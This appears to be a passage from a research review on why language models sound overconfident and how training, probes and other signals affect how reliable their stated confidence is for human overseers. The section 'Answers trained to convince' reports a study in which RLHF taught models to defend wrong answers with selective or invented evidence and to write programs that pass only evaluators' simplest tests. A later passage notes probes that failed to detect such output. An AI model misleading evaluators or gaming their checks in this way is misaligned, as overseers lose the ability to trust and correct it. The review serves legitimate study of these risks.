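If this reward model works the same way, the gap of 5.89 between the plain and hedged averages corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the plain version. The actual raters' preference was much weaker. In the ratings used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% compared with 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

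So raters were biased against hedging rather than in favour of emphasis, and the reward model seems to have greatly amplified a small bias. However, few real responses stop after "I think it's", so the reward model's scores for such fragments may not be typical. Raters may also have rejected some hedged responses because they were worse in other ways.

A preference for plain statements is enough to make a model sound too certain. Zhou and colleagues had people decide whether to rely on an AI's answers to hard questions about capitals or look the answers up themselves. The participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

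In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of identical responses and added a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested consistently favoured the version with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad.

Newer reward models still have this kind of bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a major leaderboard for reward models. The researchers compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five tended to score plain wrong answers above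 hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged only the right answers, the models' accuracy in picking them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%.

A biased reward model may not make a language model overconfident, because training prompts rarely ask for a confidence score and the bias may therefore have little effect. Leng and colleagues tested this by training versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When they used ordinary prompts, the effect on stated confidence was mixed. When the models answered without written reasoning, ECE fell on four of six question sets for Llama and rose slightly on five of six for Mistral.

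They then added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-question prompts, so that the reward model's bias could affect the scores. Each model's expected calibration error (ECE) was now higher after preference training than before it on five of the six question sets.

Finally, they kept those prompts but corrected the reward model, training it to favour high confidence in good responses and low confidence in poor ones. Both models then had a lower ECE on all six question sets than with the uncorrected reward model, and similar accuracy. On one set of science questions, Llama's ECE was 0.027 instead of 0.096.

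This is the best causal evidence that reward models affect stated confidence, because the researchers changed only the reward model between the last two versions. It does not show what effect a neutral reward model would have, since the corrected one rewarded models for stating low confidence in poor answers.

### Damage to internal probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 suggests that preference training can make a model's token probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy, as well as changing how it talks. In a figure from the report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy, but after reinforcement learning they did not.

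The two kinds of training reward different things. Suppose that a sentence continues with word A 70% of the time and with word B the other 30%. In pretraining, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

If an outcome's true frequency is 70%, the expected log loss is 0.61 when the model's probability q is 70% and 0.93 when q is 95%. The loss is lowest when q is 70%, so pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

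Preference training favours certainty even when one answer is only slightly better than another. Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The average reward is 1.7 if the model writes A 70% of the time, 1.95 at 95%, and 2 if it always writes A. In practice, developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did concentrate a model's probabilities for the first token of its response on fewer options.

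Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular form of preference training that uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained on example responses were both better calibrated than a version trained on example responses and then with DPO. This fits the explanation above, because training on example responses uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining. The paper measured confidence by how often a model's answers agreed in meaning, so DPO damaged the calibration of consistency as well.

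In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave more than 22,000 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained versions. They counted the wrong answers with a token probability of 95% or more, the errors that matter most to someone relying on that probability. Each post-trained model gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as its base model. Mistral 7B's count rose from 97 to 1,366. Its right answers at that level also rose, from 2,378 to 4,133, but the share of its near-certain answers that were wrong increased from about 4% to 25%.

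Some of that increase has other causes. The post-trained models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate overall, and the researchers prompted the two groups differently. When they gave three of the post-trained models the same kind of prompt as the base models, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common. The exact multiples are uncertain because the counts for Qwen3-8B's base model differ between the two comparisons (50 and 92), but the increase is too large to come from lower accuracy alone.

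Huang and colleagues also tested whether DPO itself contributes. The loss that DPO minimises keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.002 at 6. The researchers added a limit on the gap that depends on how uncertain the model is. Mistral 7B made up to 35.3% fewer near-certain errors when trained with this version than with standard DPO. The unlimited gap therefore seems to cause some of these errors, though most remained.

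The loss of calibration affects both stated confidence and token probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. With the same prompt, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities was 0.06 in the base models and 0.19 in the instruction-tuned ones. It rose to 0.22 with the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the model's.

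The models also stated a percentage for each of the four options. Average ECE calculated from these percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.55, and to 0.61 with the template. These comparisons cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training, because finished chat models have usually had both.

### Rewarding guesses

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers the score. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns zero. Answering therefore gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the answer is almost certainly wrong.

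Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 of them right by chance, and scores about 70. The second model ranks higher, although it gave about 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep giving confident wrong answers after post-training in large part because benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave none. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains invented facts.

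They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and telling the model the rule. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point. At 75%, it loses 3 (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula). With a 3-point penalty, the model that guessed would score 70 − 90 = −20, while the one that declined would still score 60.

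*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that developers improve what they measure, and they mostly measure accuracy. The incentive to guess is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning, as they often do for maths and programming. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding only correctness can encourage guessing in training, for the same reason as on a test.

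Grading only the answer better explains why a model would answer instead of declining than why it would claim to be 95% sure. Under such grading, a guess gets the same score whether the model adds "I'm only 30% sure" or "I'm 95% sure". Preference training gives a more direct reason to leave out the doubt, because raters and reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express it.

The argument also shows only that the incentive exists. Kalai and colleagues did not train models with and without the penalty, so they cannot say how much overconfidence the incentive causes. The earlier finding that models barely respond to a penalty described in a prompt does not settle this either, because a prompt, unlike training, does not change a model's parameters.

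### Confidence in its own answers

Chat models also state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They put the answer in the model's part of the conversation in one version and in the user's part in the other.

Across the six open-weight models, average confidence was 18 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answers when the model gave its confidence as a percentage. The difference was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the token "True", and 27 points when the model chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

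The researchers measured the model's confidence in each of the four options for every question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence levels should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to come from the model.

It can be reasonable to treat one's own answer as evidence. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, people do this because their answer carries information about what they saw. But in this experiment, the researchers put each option in turn in the model's part of the conversation, so an option's presence there gave no information about which answer the model would have chosen. The bias also appeared on three other tests, including one with the same questions but no list of options, where it averaged between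 8 and 20 points.

A tendency to please the user would produce the opposite bias, making models more confident in the user's answers. The bias may come partly from the wording, because the researchers asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. It is also unclear which stage of training produces it. People often defend what they have already said, so a model could learn the habit from text, but it could also learn it from conversations in which the assistant stands by its answers.

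### When post-training helps

Post-training does not always make calibration worse. Tian and colleagues found that the confidence ChatGPT stated was better calibrated than the consistency of its answers. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the token probabilities of an RLHF model by dividing all its scores by the same number. This suggests that RLHF had mostly made the probabilities too extreme, since such a simple correction could not have restored lost information.

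*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared calibration before and after fine-tuning in models that answer questions about images. Calibration got worse on some sets of questions, but more often it improved.

The effect also depends on what someone uses the confidence for. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares three ways of training reasoning models. After training on a teacher model's correct reasoning, token-level confidence was particularly useful for deciding when to stop reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it was most useful for picking reliable answers from several finished attempts. In on-policy distillation, a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own attempts. After this training, higher confidence tended to go with worse answers, so keeping only the most confident attempts made the results worse.

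The same type of training can have opposite effects on different models. Xia and colleagues found that DPO, or a later round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, raised the TracVC ratio for OLMo-7B and Llama 3 8B but not for the two OLMo2 models. These steps generally did not move a model's ratio across 1. If the ratio is a valid measure, pretraining may therefore have more influence than these steps on whether a model draws on texts about the subject or texts about confidence.

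Comparing a base model with a finished chat model cannot explain these differences, because developers change the data, the training objective and the conversation format between the two. Leng and colleagues' corrected reward model and Huang and colleagues' limit on DPO are more informative because each changes one part of the process, but both teams tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues traced inflated scores to a small set of components in two instruction-tuned models. They suggest looking for those components at each stage of training, which could show whether post-training creates them or strengthens existing ones.

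## Can training make a model's self-reports trustworthy?

If some kinds of training make models sound too certain, other kinds might correct them. Developers first have to decide what a model's stated confidence should match. It could match how often the model's answers are right, or it could match the model's internal certainty, which researchers usually estimate from how consistent its answers are.

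These two targets can conflict. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 95 of the 100 times it is asked for the capital of Australia. If it states 95% confidence, its report is faithful because it matches the model's consistency. But the capital is Canberra, so 95% is much too high. A model can't be expected to state 0% for a mistake it has no sign of, but it could learn how often such answers are right. If only 70% of the answers it repeats 95 times in 100 are right, stating 70% for all of them would be well calibrated but not faithful.

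### Why squared error rewards honesty

*Beyond Binary Rewards* aims at the factual target. Its training penalises a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's statement affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24. Stating 95% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625, and so does stating 25%, because both are 35 points away from 60%.

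Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome keeps the model from benefiting by exaggerating. If the penalty were the plain difference, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% confidence, but only 0.41 for stating 95%. Statisticians call a penalty that is lowest on average for honest probabilities a proper scoring rule.

The remaining penalty, p(1 − p), is also zero when an answer is certain to be wrong, so a model could say that the capital of Australia is "banana", state 0% confidence and lose nothing. To prevent this, the training adds one point for a right answer. A model that states its confidence honestly then scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and zero for "banana". It scores highest by giving its most probable answer and reporting that answer's probability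 of being right.

This does not work with every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty and the same one-point bonus, the 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, so "banana" would be the better choice.

The proof shows which report gets the highest reward, but training may not teach the model to give that report. Training also cannot give a model information it lacks. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

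### Training against the facts

*Beyond Binary Rewards* calls its method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a confidence score.

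Another copy of the model, trained with a reward for correctness alone, was right 63.0% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.03 with nearly the same accuracy, 62.1%. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the model trained for correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

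Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic rule. They avoided the "banana" problem by training only the confidence score that the model gave after its answer. This left the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA unchanged at 63%.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the confidence it should state, without using rewards. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, made such examples for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and for Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how often the most common one appeared, and looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right. If the model gave the same answer nine times out of ten, and such answers were right 60% of the time, the example stated a confidence of about 60%, matching the accuracy rather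 than the 90% agreement.

*ConfTuner* (2025) also uses fine-tuning, but applies a proper scoring rule to the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of confidence scores.

The table shows how three of these methods performed on questions like those in training and on new kinds of question. The supervised results are for GPT-4.1 mini, trained on academic questions, school maths and trivia together. Each pair of figures shows results before and after training.

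| Training method | Test questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | HotpotQA (as in training) | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 |
| | Six new sets, averaged | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Rewarding Doubt | TriviaQA (as in training) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| | Medical exams | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| | Common sense | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Supervised | TriviaQA (as in training) | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
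| | Medical reasoning | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| | Legal reasoning | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| | Common misconceptions | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On new ones the error usually fell by less, and on common misconceptions it rose. This is not surprising, because learning how often it is right about trivia doesn't teach a model how often it is right about law. Discrimination improved on every new set, although the gain on legal questions could be due to chance. But on new questions the trained models still gave a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of comparisons. The RLCR model still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

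### A failed attempt

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried supervised fine-tuning on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers. He registered his plan and success criteria before collecting results.

For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he sampled ten answers, counted how many were right, and converted the count into a confidence level, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, this is a factual target, because counting right answers requires an answer key. The model that answers "Sydney" every time is perfectly consistent but would get a target of 5%.

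Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions to which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false answers. The model had answered most of these correctly all ten times, so nearly all the training examples listed a confidence of 95%. Training on them taught the model to report 95%. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57% to 50%, and the experiment failed by his own criteria.

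He then put the other 893 questions back, a step his plan had not included. This time AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 he got from the spread of the model's token probabilities. When he shuffled the confidence levels among the questions before training, AUROC stayed at chance (0.501), so the gain depended on matching each level to the right question.

However, the rescued model used almost only two confidence levels rather than a full scale, stating 5% for about half of its answers and 95% for nearly all the rest. The first group was right 22% of the time and the second 77%, so its stated confidence was still 17 percentage points too low in the first group and 18 too high in the second. Its accuracy was also still 50%. The experiment needs to be repeated because Cacioli changed the plan after seeing it fail, but the explanation for the first failure, that a model cannot learn when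 to express doubt from examples that contain almost none, is convincing.

### Training for faithfulness

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) is the purest example of training for faithfulness. It uses DPO to bring a model's stated confidence closer to its token probability, without checking whether its answers are right. If the token probability overstates how often the model is right, a perfectly trained model's stated confidence will overstate it by the same amount.

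Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to report confidence that matches the consistency of its answers. The model writes several responses to a question and gives each sentence a confidence score. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in a sentence from how well it agrees with other sampled responses, and reward scores close to that estimate. They add smaller rewards for correctness and factual calibration to limit the damage to both. Without such rewards, a model could become perfectly faithful to its internal confidence by always giving the same wrong answer with 100% confidence.

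Like many forms of reinforcement learning, this training strengthens responses that score above the average for their group. The new element is a second question, in which the model predicts what share of its confidence scores will turn out to be faithful. If a response is more faithful than average, the researchers multiply its lead by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

Suppose a response leads the average by 0.20 and 80% of its scores are faithful. If the model predicted 90%, Z is 0.99 and the lead rises to about 0.40. If it predicted 20%, Z is 0.64 and the lead rises to about 0.33. Training therefore favours faithful responses that the model also judged accurately.

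Liu and colleagues trained their models on 2,000 questions about obscure facts and tested them on ten question sets, including maths and science. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1 with a revised version of Yona and colleagues' measure, so the scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Special prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
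| Earlier fine-tuning method | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Same training without the second question | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Full method | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Much larger commercial models scored lower even with the special prompt, at 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5. In a second step, another model turned the numerical scores into hedges such as "probably", and the results hardly changed.

Training Qwen3 without the second question raised its faithfulness from 0.53 to 0.75 on the kind of question used in training, but lowered it to 0.20 on one of the other sets. When the second question was included, the model scored at least 0.82 on all ten sets. It is less clear why predicting its own faithfulness would help a model transfer what it has learned.

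*From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also aims to make models report their internal state. Its method, CogAlign, samples ten answers to each question and sets a target based on the share of right answers and how much the wrong ones vary. If seven answers are right and the other three are the same mistake, the target is 70%. If the three are all different, it rises to about 74%, because no single wrong answer competes strongly with the right one. Ten different wrong answers give a target of 0%.

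When a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, a faithful report of its internal certainty would be 100%, while the ideal based on accuracy would be 0%. CogAlign sets the target at 25%. In most cases, its target is closer to accuracy than to internal certainty.

On trivia and common-sense questions, CogAlign lowered Mistral 7B's average ECE from 0.273 to 0.078, compared with 0.153 for Rewarding Doubt. Training towards only the share of right answers gave 0.148, so also considering the variety of mistakes helped. But Li and colleagues judged confidence only by calibration and discrimination, which compare it with correctness. Their results therefore do not show whether the model's reports became more faithful.

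### Steering the report

Miao and Ungar correct a model's stated confidence without retraining the model. Their probe estimates how likely the model is to solve a problem. On a separate set of problems, they measure how far each strength of steering moves the model's average confidence score. For each new problem, they can then choose the strength that should bring the score to the probe's estimate.

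On competition maths problems, this lowered the expected calibration error from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar describe their aim as faithfulness, but the probe predicts accuracy, so the target is again factual.

The corrected report gets its calibration from the probe, so a developer could show users the probe's estimate directly instead. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong report can be corrected while a model is running, at least on the kind of problem the researchers used to fit the probe and choose the steering.

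### What developers ask for

Developers' written standards combine the two targets. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has. The first request is for evidential confidence, which is a stricter standard than statistical calibration, and the second is for faithfulness.

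*On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Being truthful about uncertainty sounds like the faithful target, but being truthful about knowledge also depends on the facts, because nobody can know something false, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

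Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026) says OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the spec.

When the two targets conflict, a developer cannot fully satisfy both by changing only the model's self-reports. The model that keeps answering "Sydney" would have to answer less consistently or learn the right answer.

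### Self-knowledge or better numbers?

AUROC rose in most of these experiments, so the trained models' reports contained more information about which answers were right. A lower calibration error alone would not show this, because a model could also remove the error by stating its average accuracy for every answer.

Cacioli's training may have improved Gemma's ability to report information that its activations already contained. Before training, a probe of the model's middle layers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the 0.774 that its reports reached after training. Better reporting would still be useful, and this explanation fits Miao and Ungar's view that stated confidence fails to use information the model has.

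Another possibility is that the model learned which kinds of question are hard, which an outsider could also learn. *Beyond Binary Rewards* offers some evidence on this. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read the conventionally trained model's solutions and estimate whether they were right. On HotpotQA, this judge had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.69 for the RLCR model's judgments of its own answers. On maths, the judge did better (0.78 compared with 0.67). But when the researchers tested the versions trained on HotpotQA on new kinds of question, the RLCR model did better (0.68 compared with 0.58). Judging its own answers may have given it an advantage there, but the two models also had different training and judged different solutions.

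Steyvers and colleagues also showed models two questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. If training on confidence scores improves a model's general sense of what it knows, it should improve these comparisons too. On the three new subjects, confidence training did not help GPT-4.1 mini pick the question it answered more consistently. In medicine, it did help the model pick the question it got right, but there was no clear improvement in the other two subjects. Training on comparisons did not improve the confidence scores. Training on both tasks together improved GPT-4.1 mini's performance on both, but Llama's comparisons were no better than after comparison training alone.

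The researchers conclude that the models learned two separate routines. This is the best evidence here that training can improve one kind of report without improving self-knowledge in general. It isn't conclusive, because a model might have a general sense of what it knows and still need practice expressing it in each format.

Liu and colleagues report that their models became better at predicting their own faithfulness during training. But if a model always predicts 90%, its predictions will become more accurate as its actual score approaches 90%, even if its ability to assess itself has not improved.

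For a more direct test, researchers could wait until the model's confidence training has finished and then teach it the birthplaces of 200 obscure people, without any confidence scores. They could then ask it about those people and 200 equally obscure others. If its reports reflect its own knowledge, its confidence should rise for the first group and stay low for the second. If it has only learned that questions about obscure people are hard, its confidence should stay low for both.

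The test would need a third group of people, whose names appear in the new training text as often as the first group's but without their birthplaces. If the model's confidence rose as much for the third group as for the first, that confidence would reflect familiarity rather than knowledge, as people's confidence often does.

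## Which confidence signal should an overseer rely on?

An overseer is anyone who decides whether to accept, check or reject a model's answer, such as a nurse reading a chatbot's advice or an engineer whose system handles thousands of answers a day. Most overseers start with their own impression of whether an answer looks right. That impression is also a confidence signal, and researchers have measured how well it works.

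### What people believe about a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The participants never saw the models' internal probabilities.

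Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, so the exact figures may not hold for everyday questions.

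In another experiment, the researchers varied the explanations shown to 179 people. People trusted answers less when the explanation began "I am not sure" and more when it was long. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. People can therefore use information about a model's uncertainty, but the usual explanations leave it out.

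Better estimates did not lead to better answers, however. A non-expert can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so the model giving advice, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. This made the results easier to interpret, because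 following the advice would have been sensible if it had been good.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without access to the model and 6% of the time with it. In the third experiment, access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Koriat's students similarly felt more confident once they had an answer, even a wrong one.

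Money helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with access to the model asked for its advice less often and got 17% right, still about half the 33% that people without access got right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and with no money at stake the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

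The participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong, and a model that is usually right deserves more trust. These experiments therefore show the effects of misplaced trust but don't measure how often people misplace it.

### Answers trained to convince

An overseer's impression becomes less reliable when developers train a model on such impressions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had a version of Llama 2 7B read long passages, choose between two answers to a question, and argue for its choice. They then trained it with a reward model that imitated human judgments of such arguments. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

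The training barely changed how often the model was right but made its wrong answers more convincing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

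The same thing happened with computer programs. Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually tried only a few simple tests, so they rewarded a second model for passing the two simplest. Evaluators' error rate on its programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Both models were small, and evaluators with more than a few minutes might have caught more mistakes. But human ratings are still commonly used to train models, and the people who give them are often in a hurry.

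### Showing people a confidence signal

People who are given a confidence signal may still use it badly. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw no signal, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or uncertain words highlighted in red.

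People who saw highlighted words agreed with the model more often, perhaps because the highlighting made the rest of the answer look safe. People who saw a score for each step did not agree more often, but they searched the web less and opened fewer of the provided links. They may have relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy. The scores for steps and whole answers used stated confidence, while the highlighting used token probability, so the type of signal may have mattered as well as the level of detail.

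Zhou and colleagues found that a few misleading confidence signals can do lasting harm to people's judgment about when to rely on an AI. People played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing if they looked the answer up. For one group, Marvin always sounded sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. For another, it sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. That group also scored lower in the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording was reliable again. Each group had only about 25 people.

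Helping people check answers may work better than giving them a score. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave them misinformation. Tools for verifying its answers helped them become more sceptical.

### Five signals compared

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on impressions has five main alternatives.

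| Signal | What it tracks | Access needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is, which may partly reflect readiness to commit | The model's reply | Bunches near the top of the scale and changes with the prompt |
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write this answer after this text | Probabilities from the developer, or the model itself | Often too high after preference training or written reasoning, and changes with the prompt |
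| Consistency | How often repeated attempts agree | Several attempts at each question | A model can repeat the same mistake every time |
| Probe | Patterns in activations that went with right answers in the past | Activations, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong | May recognise only the topic, and may not work on new kinds of question |
| Track record | How often the model was right on similar tasks | Past answers with known outcomes | Goes out of date when the model or the task changes, and an overall average cannot single out a doubtful answer |

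### The case for internal signals

Token probability, consistency and probes do not depend on a model's statements about its own certainty, which preference training may have made sound more confident. In their review, Steyvers and Peters conclude that measures based on token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Kim and Kang found the same on average when they measured the answer's token probability after the prompt that had produced it.

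Combining internal signals can help further. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether a claim is true and usually take the difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false" as its certainty. They then have the model explain the claim several times, sometimes assuming the claim is true and sometimes assuming it is false. A model that knows the facts should give much the same facts either way, so the more its explanations contradict each other, the lower their consistency score.

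The final score is the harmonic mean of certainty and consistency, which stays low if either is low. With a certainty of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.3, it is

2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45,

while the ordinary average would be 0.60. On a set of scientific claims, this score lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.129, compared with 0.235 for its stated confidence. On another set, GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.394 to 0.208. These figures concern calibration, and a better-calibrated score does not necessarily rank answers better.

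Probes can reveal more than the other signals, but a probe built for one kind of failure may not detect another. Wen and colleagues tested a type of probe on misleading output from their own models, and it did no better than chance. The same type of probe had been almost perfect (AUROC 0.993) at detecting a model that another group of researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. A probe trained to predict correctness might have done better on the misleading output.

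The main practical problem is access. An overseer who uses a commercial model through a chat window can't see its activations and often can't see its token probabilities.

### The case for stated confidence

Anyone who can talk to a model can ask it how sure it is. They can also ask the original question several times and check whether the answers agree, but ten attempts take about ten times as much compute as one, which is a lot when the model reasons at length before each answer.

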